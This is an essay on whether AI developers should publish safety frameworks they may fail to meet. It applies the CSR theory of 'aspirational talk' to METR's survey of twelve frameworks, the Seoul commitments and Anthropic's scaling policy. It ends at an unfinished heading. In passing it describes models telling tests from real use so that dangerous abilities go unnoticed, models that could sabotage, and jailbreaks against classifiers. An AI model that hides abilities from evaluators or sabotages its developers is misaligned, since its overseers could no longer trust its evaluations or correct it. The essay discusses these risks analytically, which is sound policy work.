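# Aspirational talk as a defense of publishing AI safety commitments that firms may not meet

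## Safety frameworks and the gap between words and practice

A safety framework is a policy that sets out how an AI developer will test its most capable models for severe risks, such as helping someone build biological weapons, and what safeguards it will apply. Developers often write these policies before the models they cover exist, and sometimes before anyone knows how to build the safeguards. A developer therefore has to decide whether to publish a standard it may fail to meet or only commitments it is sure to keep.

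Suppose a company expects within two years to train a model that a hostile state would want to steal, and its present security would not keep that state out. The company could publicly promise not to train the model until its security is good enough. If the engineering proves harder than expected, or if rivals press ahead, it must break the promise or fall behind. It could instead publicly promise to maintain its present security. It would almost certainly keep that promise, but that would do very little to prevent the theft.

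Business scholars considered whether companies should publish commitments they may not meet long before AI developers faced the question. Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is what companies do for workers, communities and the environment beyond what the law requires, and companies often claim or promise more of it than they deliver. In 2013 the organizational communication scholars Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen called such statements "aspirational talk", meaning public descriptions of an organization or its goals that its current practice does not yet match. They defended this talk, within limits. They wrote about CSR, not AI, so anyone who applies their defense to AI safety frameworks has to argue that it also holds there.

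### What a framework contains

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed policies of this type in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks published as of December 2025 and lists how many contain each of nine elements.

Most frameworks center on capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would call for new safeguards if a model gained them. Nine of the twelve have such thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Evaluations test how close a model is to a threshold. Nine frameworks cover when or how often the company will run them, but only seven include an intention to draw out everything the model can do. This matters because a careless test can make a capable model look harmless.

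All twelve frameworks include measures to stop users from misusing the model, some provision for accountability, such as oversight by a board or outside reviewers, and some provision for revising the policy. Eleven include measures to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, since anyone who copies them has the model. Fewer frameworks contain conditions for stopping when safeguards are not good enough. Nine have conditions for halting a release, and eight have conditions for halting development.

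METR's count covers only whether an element is present, and companies word the same element very differently. xAI, for example, describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe "if-then commitments", which link thresholds to safeguards. A developer defines a threshold in advance and commits to respond in a specified way if a model reaches it. Their example concerns weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, details such a threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

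A company has to test a model to find out whether it can do this. METR reports that Anthropic ran trials of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, checked how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. The "then" is a set of safeguards that Anthropic calls its ASL-3 protections. They include classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), controls on which trusted users may bypass the classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model's weights.

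Test results seldom show clearly whether the condition in an if-then commitment has been met. Several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues record that these developers applied the heavier safeguards as a precaution. The developer also usually sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result, so even a precisely worded commitment can leave the company a lot of discretion.

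### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic issued the first version of its policy on September 19, 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. A summit in Seoul in May 2024 turned the practice of these three companies into something like an industry norm. There, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Mistral AI in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu AI in China.

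The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, are short and voluntary. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. The companies also agreed to assign people and money to the work and to be open about how they carried it out, except where openness would increase risks or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit.

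Some of the clauses require less than they seem to. The signatories agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their models, so a company that involves none of them could comply by saying so. The text also lets a company change its approach over time if it publishes its reasons.

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By METR's count, twelve of them had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The other eight had not met this commitment, the easiest on the list to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the remaining two, IBM had summarized its existing practices without addressing severe risks in a framework, and Samsung had published a framework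 for AI that runs on its devices.

Publication is no longer purely voluntary for the largest developers. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and it has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment. Several leading developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still finds that these have "weak teeth".

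### Legitimacy, decoupling and recoupling

In their 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the standard explanation for why organizations adopt policies and then don't follow them. Organizations need legitimacy, the general belief that their conduct is proper, because it brings them support and freedom to operate. A mining company that people regard as decent will find it easier to get permits, loans and recruits. A company can earn legitimacy by adopting the policies, offices and procedures that outsiders expect of a decent company, but those procedures can get in the way of daily work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations often respond by keeping the formal policy for the outside world, carrying on working as before, and avoiding looking too closely at the difference.

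This lasting gap between formal policy and actual conduct is called decoupling. For example, a factory may have a written rule that a mechanic inspects every machine each week. Signed inspection forms are on file, but nobody has looked at the machines for months. The owner may have meant the rule when he wrote it and then found that inspections held up production.

The gap can also close, which is called recoupling. Suppose the factory's insurer asks to see the forms, or a new mechanic insists on following the rule, and the weekly inspections begin. In a 2012 review titled *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued that growing demands for accountability make it harder for organizations to keep a policy on paper only. They also warned that an organization may carry out its policy faithfully and still not achieve the policy's purpose. For example,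 the mechanic might inspect every machine each week but use a checklist that omits the part that breaks.

AI developers face an acute form of that last problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A developer might run every evaluation in its framework and still misjudge what its model can do.

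Even the simple gap between policy and conduct is harder to see at an AI developer than in the factory. Much of a safety framework covers what the company will do once a model reaches a threshold, and until that happens there is no conduct to compare with the policy. The wording is often vague too, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the same twelve companies, concludes that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether a company has kept them. There are still few outside checks of compliance, and no standard audit existed when Bengio and colleagues wrote.

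An easier way to close the gap is to lower the policy until it matches the practice. Developers can do this because they reserve the right to revise their policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and July 2026. A revision may also raise a standard or correct a mistake, so the number of versions alone doesn't show that the policy was weakened. But because policies can change, a match between a company's current policy and its current practice is weak evidence of recoupling unless one knows what the earlier policy required.

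### Commitments, goals and recommendations

How serious a gap is depends on what the company said. In a hard commitment, the firm states that it will or will not do a specified thing, and doing otherwise is a breach. The Seoul text contains a strong one, in which the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds, though it is softened by letting them set the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's policy contains a narrower one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to keep at least its ASL-3 protections on models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

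A public goal is a published target that a firm says it will try to reach and report on, without promising to reach it. Anthropic lists such goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and describes them as "not hard commitments". *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the February 2026 wording of one goal, which concerned red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. It aimed to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method that would find at least as much as all those outsiders together. It had "moderate confidence" of success because this was a research problem. If it missed the target, it would owe the public an explanation but would not have broken a promise. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the goal early, after comparing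 an automated system with the rewards programs it had run that year for its biological-weapons classifiers.

A company commits itself to even less when it makes a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic, for instance, recommends that any developer whose models could automate the work of large research teams have security at roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organization RAND. It says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally, because a developer that paused alone might let less careful ones take the lead. Anthropic separated its own plans from its advice to the industry in the 2026 revision of its policy, and GovAI notes that some of the recommendations had previously been commitments.

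Goals and recommendations are plainly aspirational. A hard commitment can also be aspirational if the firm making it does not yet have the means to keep it, but readers cannot tell this from the wording.

### The two positions

Some argue that developers should publish safety standards they may fail to meet. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he hopes a company will try very hard to put certain safeguards in place if its policy forbids training a certain model without them. He thinks the promise doesn't have to be ironclad for this to work, as long as falling short would be embarrassing.

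Critics of this defense argue that a safety standard does harm when a company keeps it only loosely. The company gains a reputation for care just by publishing a document, and lawmakers who believe the industry is handling the problem feel less need to pass a binding law. On this view, the company has already benefited from its commitments by the time it becomes clear that it is not meeting them.

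## The argument that talk ahead of practice can improve practice

*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013) argues that a gap between a company's words and its conduct is "not necessarily a bad thing", because it can prompt the company to improve, even if the company never fully lives up to what it said. Most writers on CSR instead treat such a gap as a fault that the company should remove. The three authors later developed the idea in *Timely Hypocrisy?* (2020), which follows these gaps over time, and *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), which examines how talk leads to action and why it often doesn't.

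Across the three articles, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Talk about a better future does more than describe a company's plans. It can help to bring that future about.
2. Large changes take years, so a company that announces one before completing it will say more than it does for some time.
3. The gap gives employees, campaigners, journalists and regulators something to hold the company to.
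4. If they press for action in the right way, the company changes its conduct.
5. If they condemn every gap as hypocrisy, companies publish lower ideals, and critics have less to hold them to.

Christensen and colleagues conclude that the public should tolerate some gaps between talk and practice for a time while pressing companies to close them. Their examples come from corporate social responsibility, but they expect similar dynamics wherever an organization pursues complex ideals that extend into an unknown future.

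### How talk can be a kind of action

The claim that talk can bring something about goes back to the philosopher John Austin's 1962 book *How to Do Things with Words*. Austin called an utterance performative when saying it performs an act, as when a priest declares a couple married or someone says "I apologize". He first contrasted performatives with plain descriptions, but he later gave up the sharp distinction because describing something is also an act.

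Austin distinguished three levels of an utterance. Suppose a furniture maker that gets a third of its wood from certified forests announces that it will get all of it from them in eight years. The locutionary level is the sentence itself. The illocutionary level is the force with which the company says it. Here the company is committing itself, and an official announcement has more force than a manager's remark over lunch. The perlocutionary level is the effect on hearers. The purchasing department may start looking for new suppliers, a campaign group may note the date, or hearers may ignore the announcement.

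An utterance works only under certain conditions, which Austin called felicity conditions. There must be an accepted procedure, and authorized people must carry it out with the right words in a suitable setting. If a wedding guest pronounces the couple married, the words "misfire". Philosophers usually also require the speaker to be sincere, but Christensen and colleagues set this aside because outsiders can hardly tell what a company's spokesperson really thinks.

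The words spoken at a wedding take effect within minutes, through steps everyone knows. No such convention connects the furniture maker's announcement to the wood it buys eight years later. In the meantime, suppliers may raise their prices, a new chief executive may have other priorities, and campaigners may move on to another company. Christensen and colleagues quote the communication scholar François Cooren, who wrote that perlocution begins "where the liberty and free will of the other begins". A company can therefore succeed in committing itself and still change nothing.

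It is also often unclear how far a company has committed itself. "We will be CO2 neutral by 2030" is a promise, but most CSR statements are closer to "Sustainability remains an integral part of our objective and values". The paper therefore uses the term "aspirational talk" instead of "promises". Some of this talk is openly about the future ("we aim for"), and some describes the ideal as if the company had already reached it. Soft wording doesn't fully protect the company, because audiences may treat even a vague statement as a promise.

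Many organizational scholars had concluded from Austin that talk is action. The three authors partly agreed but thought the slogan could imply that nothing needs to happen after the talk. People who demand action on climate change, for example, are rarely asking for more statements. The 2021 article is therefore mostly about what happens between an announcement and the conduct it describes.

### Who acts on the talk

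The company's own employees are one audience. In *Formative Perspectives on the Relation Between CSR Communication and CSR Practices*, Schoeneborn, Morsing and Crane (2020) explain that the 2013 argument relies on "auto-communication", in which an organization influences itself when it addresses outsiders. Few outsiders read a CSR report closely, but employees may read it with great interest. A buyer at the furniture maker who has long wanted certified timber can now point to the announcement when a colleague objects to the cost.

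Outsiders provide the other source of pressure. A visible gap between what a company says and what it does attracts attention and gives critics what Christensen and colleagues call "ammunition". The company may also anticipate this pressure. According to Emerald Publishing, one executive called public statements about CSR a "commitment device" in an interview with the researcher Lisa Koep.

An attractive aspiration may also lead competitors to announce similar ones, and the 2020 article suggests that such shared expectations can become self-fulfilling. If five furniture makers say they will buy only certified timber, forest owners have a reason to get certified, which makes all five announcements easier to fulfill. Competitors might instead copy the announcement and wait for somebody else to pay for the change, a possibility the article does not explore.

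### What makes talk work at each stage

Christensen and colleagues describe four phases of aspirational talk: exploration, formulation, implementation and evaluation. They use this order for convenience, but in practice the phases overlap, and a company may go back to an earlier one. What helps talk succeed in one phase can make it fail in another.

In exploration, people work out what an ideal would require. The authors' typical case is a brainstorm. Staff at the furniture maker might discuss whether to buy certified wood, use less wood or repair old chairs. The talk succeeds if it produces new ideas, which requires that people can speak freely without anyone expecting immediate action. The authors think decoupling is useful here because one department can try out an ideal while the others carry on as before. But this only works for a while, because participants eventually lose patience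 if nothing follows, and some will refuse to take part.

In formulation, senior managers put the ambition into words, often as a vision statement. Vagueness helps at this point because it lets people with different interpretations believe they support the same message. Managers who disagree about certified timber, for example, can all support "responsible sourcing". Eisenberg, a communication scholar whom the authors draw on, called the deliberate use of vagueness to reach one's goals "strategic ambiguity".

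The authors recognize that companies can abuse this. A vague statement lets managers deny any particular interpretation and claim that their conduct matches their words. In new fields where the public knows little, some companies try to define terms such as "accountability" or "transparency" in their own way before outsiders make demands. Vagueness can also backfire by causing cynicism or inviting interpretations the company did not want. When the oil company BP adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", critics responded with spoofs and more pressure to phase out fossil fuels.

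In the implementation phase, people expect the words to have consequences. The typical document is a strategic plan, and the vagueness that helped managers agree is now a problem. The furniture maker has to name a certification scheme and say how much of its wood will qualify each year. Talk succeeds in this phase if it gets people to press for action. That depends on a tension between the common belief that companies should do what they say and the equally common suspicion that they don't. People who hold both look for gaps between words and actions and are bothered by the ones they find.

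Talk fails in this phase if nobody pays attention, and it can also fail if there is too much of it. When companies keep announcing ambitious goals, people get bored or disillusioned and stop expecting the next announcement to matter. The authors call this "aspirational inflation". Empty announcements from one company could therefore weaken sincere ones from another.

In the evaluation phase, people ask whether the company did what it said, and a company that fell short has to decide how to respond. It can stay silent, deny the criticism, blame events outside its control, say new information made the change of course necessary, or accept responsibility and promise to do better. The authors treat the excuse as typical of this phase. An excuse works only if the audience is willing to listen and already thinks the company fell short, since an excuse for something nobody had noticed raises suspicion.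 Excuses also become less effective with repeated use. An aspiration is not a legal contract, so the company mainly risks its reputation and the trust of its partners.

In this scheme, talk succeeds when it has the effect its phase calls for, which need not be better conduct. A vision statement succeeds if managers agree on it, and an excuse succeeds if people accept it. The furniture maker could hold a lively brainstorm, publish a vision that all its managers like and, eight years later, persuade everyone that the timber market was to blame. Its talk would have succeeded in three of the four phases even though the company was still buying the same wood. The case for tolerating gaps therefore depends almost entirely on implementation, the only phase in which talk succeeds by creating pressure to act.

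The scheme also gives managers little reason to enter that phase. Vague wording makes it easier for them to agree at the start and to excuse themselves at the end, so they benefit from keeping it vague. The paper predicts that if managers don't become precise on their own, employees and outsiders will force them to.

### Four ways of handling a gap over time

The 2020 article is partly a reply to the organization theorist Nils Brunsson, who argued that talking about an action makes an organization less likely to take it, because the talk already satisfies the audience. Christensen and colleagues accept that this happens but object that Brunsson looks mainly at the short term. They argue that talk that replaces action this year may still lead to action later. They describe four ways companies deal with charges of hypocrisy, two concerning the future and two concerning the past.

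In aspirational talk, a company describes a future that its present conduct contradicts. The authors cite BP's slogan and Shell's ideal of "Net Zero Emissions", though both companies' business was oil and gas. They also cite Hershey, Mars, Nestlé and Toms, which all expressed support for ending child slavery, although films and studies show that cheap cocoa from West Africa still depends on child labor. Such statements look hypocritical when companies make them, but the authors think they can lead to better conduct if people take the goals seriously and demand that the company follow up.

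With deferment, a company keeps the goal but delays the action. Nike ran a campaign with the slogan "Equality should have no boundaries", and critics used it to point out that the company paid its own workers unequally. Instead of equalizing pay immediately, Nike gave million-dollar grants for equality in communities, and its chief executive promised a review of salaries and bonuses. The authors call such grants "displaced action" because they give the company more time while leaving the original problem unaddressed. The French oil company Total justified delay differently, saying that it had to remain in Burma, then under a military dictatorship, to bring about positive change there.

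Deferment can help critics because a company that explains a delay admits that the goal still applies. Critics can then ask for a new date and further explanation. This only works if the company explains itself publicly and people are willing to negotiate with it. The paper also notes that outsiders often know only what a company tells them, so it is hard for them to tell whether the company has delayed a goal or quietly dropped it.

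With evasion, a company distances itself from its past. Banks and law firms accused of helping clients avoid tax stressed that they had stopped years earlier. The Danish company FLSmidth ran an asbestos mine in Cyprus from 1936 to 1986. When research showed that the company had never told the miners about the risk of cancer, management replied that it had acted within the law of the time. The authors see some promise even in evasion, since a company that tries to escape its past cares about its reputation. They think this gives critics influence, provided they do not judge the company by its past alone.

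In re-narration, a company retells its past to suit its present plans, for example by appealing to its founder's values. The authors' main example is Nestlé, which in 2010 faced criticism over deforestation and peatland fires linked to its palm oil. The company replied that it shared these concerns and had committed to using certified sustainable palm oil by 2015. Critics saw this as more hypocrisy. The authors understand this reaction but argue that rejecting every such attempt leaves companies in a role from which they cannot improve. They want critics to compare the company's actual past with the past it claims, and to use the difference to demand change.

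These examples show how companies respond to criticism, but they are poor evidence that the responses lead to better conduct. The authors don't report that cocoa farming, Nike's pay or Nestlé's sourcing eventually matched the companies' words. IKEA, the example with the most progress, documented that its work in India had reduced child labor, though doubts remained about whether it had done enough in the past. The authors base their claim that talk can improve practice on case studies of Shell, the banking industry and a few other companies.

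### Conditions for success

Nowhere do the authors claim that publishing an ideal is enough. Taken together, the articles of 2020 and 2021 require the following:

- The company states its aspiration publicly, which makes it harder to disown.
- The statement comes from someone whom people recognize as important and authorized to speak for the company.
- The company becomes more precise when it is time to implement the goal.
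- Employees and especially outsiders pay critical attention and demand action.
- The company documents its steps toward the goal, including the ones that fail.

The company controls most of these conditions. It decides what to publish, who announces it, how precise to be and what records to release. A company that wants credit for an ideal without the pressure to meet it can have a junior spokesperson announce it in vague terms and publish nothing further. Outsiders can therefore use these conditions to judge an announcement before they can know whether the company will live up to it.

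A company cannot supply its own critics, however. In the 2020 article, the authors say that aspirations need "optimal pressure", but they don't say how much that is or who should apply it. They mostly have campaigners, journalists and employees in mind, but when they discuss re-narration, they say that hypocrisy can serve responsible practice if "regulators and other stakeholders" force organizations to take their own words seriously. Binding rules could therefore count as one form of pressure. It would then be unclear how much of any improvement came from the talk and how much from the regulator, who might have achieved the same without the talk.

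### The bargain, and the argument from silence

*Timely Hypocrisy?* ends with a short speech in the voice of stakeholders, the people whom a company's conduct affects. They tell the company that they know about its present problems and its "less than glorious" past, and that they will use that past against it if they don't see progress. But they will accept what looks like hypocrisy if the company documents everything it does to improve, including efforts that fall short or take a detour. They insist on taking part and on holding the company to account throughout.

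Suppose the furniture maker planned to buy half of its wood from certified forests by the third year and has reached only 40 percent. Under this bargain it would say so, explain that two large suppliers had lost their certification, and report that its program to train new ones had failed. Campaigners would accept the delay and ask for a revised schedule and a say in it. If the company published only its successes, campaigners would have no reason to remain patient.

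The bargain requires the company to give critics evidence of its failures and trust them not to treat each failure as proof of bad faith. The critics have to give the company time without knowing whether it will use it. Christensen and colleagues say that the two sides should keep discussing what time frames are reasonable, and that nobody can permanently settle how much hypocrisy to tolerate. The critics' only sanction is to withdraw their tolerance and bring up the company's past, which works only if the company cares about its reputation.

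The authors argue that insisting companies always match their words can discourage them from publishing high ideals, because they will fear fierce accusations of hypocrisy. Fewer people will then support those ideals, and critics will have fewer inconsistencies to point out. A furniture maker that promises only to obey forestry laws will rarely be accused of hypocrisy, but nobody can use its promise to demand certified wood.

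The reasoning is plausible, but the articles offer little evidence for it. Fear does not always make companies retreat. Koep found that ambitious claims made companies in the Irish food industry uneasy and afraid of failing, but according to Christensen and colleagues, she thought this could motivate them to work harder. Schoeneborn and colleagues do describe research on "greenhushing" in the hotel industry, where businesses deliberately say less about their environmental practices than they could. But these businesses wanted to avoid making holidaymakers feel guilty, and they were withholding information about things they already did, so the research is weak evidence on whether accusations of hypocrisy lead companies to lower their ideals.

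Silence may also be less harmful than the argument assumes. Schoeneborn and colleagues cite work by Morsing and Laura Spence on small firms, whose owners often prefer to act responsibly without talking about it. Demands that they communicate more can feel like a threat to their identity and may even discourage some of their responsible practices.

The authors' account has a further difficulty. It depends on accusations of hypocrisy, because the prospect of them helps push a company to act on its words. According to the argument from silence, the same accusations stop companies from publishing high ideals. Both can be true if moderate criticism pushes companies to act and harsh criticism silences them. The authors' references to optimal pressure suggest that they have something like this in mind, but they don't show at what point criticism becomes too harsh. Nor do they show that critics could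 aim for the right level, given that each critic chooses their own tone and a company hears from all of them at once.

### Which steps carry the conclusion

In the 2020 article, the authors concede that aspirations can replace action and that a company may always be "becoming" something without ever arriving. They call this "certainly a risk when action is complex and stretched into an unknown future". They think companies most need aspirational talk in those same circumstances, since a simple change needs little advance announcement, so the risk is highest in the cases where they recommend tolerance.

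Other researchers give reasons for caution about employees, on whom auto-communication depends. Winkler, Etter and Castelló, in *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk*, argue on conceptual grounds that if a company keeps repeating its ideals to persuade itself, employees will first take an interest and then lose it as the tension between those ideals and their daily work persists. They think the company can avoid this by letting people contest the ideals and restate them to fit what responsible practice means in their own work. Lauriano, Reinecke and Etter, in *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, studied an award-winning cosmetics company and found that employees can come to see a company as hypocritical when it fails to act on the ideals it promotes.

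Both sides of the dispute think talk has effects, but they disagree about what those effects are. Brunsson thinks talk calms people down, while Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen think it can stir them up. Austin's theory is compatible with either view, because it leaves the effect on hearers open.

Large projects take a long time, so an honest company may have a gap between what it says and what it does for years, and critics should not take every such gap as proof of deceit. But this doesn't show that announcing a goal early is useful. A furniture maker that says nothing until all its wood is certified would never have a gap. Someone who prefers the company that announces its goal early has to believe that the announcement makes the change more likely or faster.

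That belief depends on the fourth step, in which people press the company and it changes its conduct in response. This step can fail if people don't press, because they haven't noticed the gap, have grown tired of such announcements or are satisfied with the company's good intentions. It can also fail if they press and the company responds in some other way, such as by setting a new deadline, giving a grant to a good cause, offering a different account of the past or lowering its goal. The authors describe most of these responses and suggest that each can still lead to change if people keep up the pressure, but that assumes the patience and attention that the step was supposed to explain.

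The argument from silence depends on the same step, because companies' ambitious talk matters much only if outsiders can turn it into action. If published ideals seldom affect conduct, the public loses little when companies stop publishing them. It might even gain, since companies could no longer use those promises to reassure people.

The authors therefore claim only that talk ahead of practice can improve practice when it is public, authoritative and eventually precise, and when people who can see what the company is doing keep pressing it to act. They say that there is "no guarantee" of recoupling, and in the 2021 article they add that they are not presenting the Shell result as representative of CSR talk in general. A few successful cases are enough to show that talk can have this effect, but whether the public should tolerate gaps between talk and practice as a general policy depends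 on how often it does and how much harm the failures cause in the meantime.

The condition about pressure also makes the thesis hard to test. If a company fails to live up to its words, a defender of the thesis can always say that the pressure was too weak or too harsh. A fair test would require researchers to define in advance what counts as enough pressure and then follow a company's aspiration over several years. Christensen and colleagues call for roughly this kind of research, which would follow a single aspiration through all four phases and record the tensions between managers' visions and the charges of hypocrisy.

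## How the argument is made for AI safety frameworks

The weakest step in the argument about corporate responsibility is the claim that public words create pressure that changes what a company does. Holden Karnofsky says he has seen this happen at an AI developer. He worked with METR on the original idea, then joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy and led the rewrite that became version 3.0. When Anthropic released that version on February 24, 2026, he published an essay, speaking only for himself, on the purpose and achievements of such policies and why he had pushed for about a year to change Anthropic's. He was defending his own work, and outsiders can't check most of what he reports about decisions inside the company. But he also describes failures, including those of ideas he had promoted.

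### What the policies were for

Karnofsky's first goal was to get developers to work urgently on safeguards so that they would not be embarrassed by falling short of a standard they had published. He calls this a "forcing function".

His second goal was to try out practices that lawmakers could later require. A law is easier to write and pass if several large developers already do what it requires, or at least agree that it matters. The third was to build a shared understanding of the risks. Developers were already testing models for dangerous abilities, and he hoped the policies would connect those tests to specific ways someone could cause harm.

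Karnofsky says that bringing about a voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal of the policies, though many people assumed it was and criticized the policies as unrealistic. METR's original proposal even suggested an exception that would let a company keep developing more capable models if its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and the company had exhausted other ways of preventing them. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

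He now thinks that this proposal relied too much on testing and politics. It depended on a company finding clear evidence of danger, early enough to prevent harm and strong enough to make governments act. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its model was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer may spend years in this "grey zone", unable to reassure the public or raise a credible alarm.

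### Where the pressure worked inside Anthropic

Karnofsky's best example of success concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. He believes Anthropic's models would be less resistant to jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons if the company had had no such policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers that screen conversations largely because the policy required this resistance. But he puts more weight on how the policy helped people coordinate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and outside companies that offered the models had to run the same checks. These people had different managers and priorities, and disagreed about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a single stated goal and an official, the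 Responsible Scaling Officer, who pursued it across departments. Karnofsky is still unsure whether the goal deserved so much effort.

The results for security were mixed. Anthropic built up its security staff faster and put a lot of work into limiting how much data can leave its systems, which makes a model's weights harder to steal. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected duller work that would have protected it against many kinds of attack. Employees also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required protection against theft by skilled engineers with authorized access, which Karnofsky considers an unrealistic aim for the time available. Others had in mind a less demanding standard that Anthropic could probably have met without the new controls.

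At the next level, the policy no longer pushed staff to work with the same urgency. People generally understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect its most capable models from state-backed thieves, and its leaders thought that models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much. Staff could attempt projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement didn't apply soon.

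The policy also gave Anthropic a reason to misjudge its own models. A finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would have required the company to slow down or stop, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments, but he says he felt the pressure. The company's public updates show how much room there was for this pressure to affect its judgments. Two weeks before the new policy came out, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like.

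He concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious, achievable and likely to remain worth achieving. He suggests that a runner will finish faster by trying for a personal record than for a world record.

His verdict on the other two goals is also mixed. Several laws now require developers to have frameworks, but he knows of none that requires specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. He sees some success in creating shared understanding. Anthropic published a report explaining why it believed that it met its ASL-3 standard, and when employees have since proposed changes to the safeguards, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain them in the next update. In this anecdotal account, a published text affected decisions that outsiders would never have seen. However, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reports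 that the company admitted the policy had not created a consensus about how risky particular models were.

### What version 3.0 contains

The old policy served as advice to the world, as a framework for judging risk and as Anthropic's own plan of work. Karnofsky wanted a separate document or section for each of these. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic lists four levels of dangerous ability and sets its own plans beside its recommendations to the industry:

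| If a model could ... | Anthropic will, whatever its rivals do, ... | It recommends that every developer ... |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| help expert-backed teams make new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes | apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the worst threats | make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which probably takes security near the fourth of RAND's five levels |
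| plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier | publish what it knows of the model's abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | make a strong argument that the model won't do this |
| automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams | pursue unusual security research, log all critical development work and test its models for dangerous tendencies | make a strong argument that state-backed users, company insiders and the model won't cause a catastrophe |

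Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage. It states no such expectation for new weapons, and it says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI that automates research. The gap between what the company promises and what it thinks safety requires is therefore widest for the most dangerous models. The recommendations are also loosely worded. Anthropic asks for strong arguments instead of a list of controls because it doesn't yet know which controls will be necessary, and it concedes that developers may disagree widely about which arguments are good. It would prefer outside bodies, ideally with legal authority, to judge the arguments.

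The Frontier Safety Roadmap contains Anthropic's public goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. All full-time employees can read it, and the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic can change the goals, but it promises to "strive to avoid" lowering them simply because it can't meet them. Karnofsky says the company chose the goals by asking who would have to help with each one and whether those people thought it was doable. He expects a missed goal to lead to public embarrassment, annoyed managers and worse performance reviews.

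Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on its public models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. In it, the company must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic promises to admit when a model poses significant risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk given what competitors have released. If the company relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, the report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must also discuss any Roadmap goals it missed, and in some cases outside experts must review the report.

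These reports are detailed enough to argue with. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) into eight numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A critic can dispute that claim without showing that the company is careless in general.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 but kept this structure. The most important additions concern thresholds and pausing.

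### The dropped pledge

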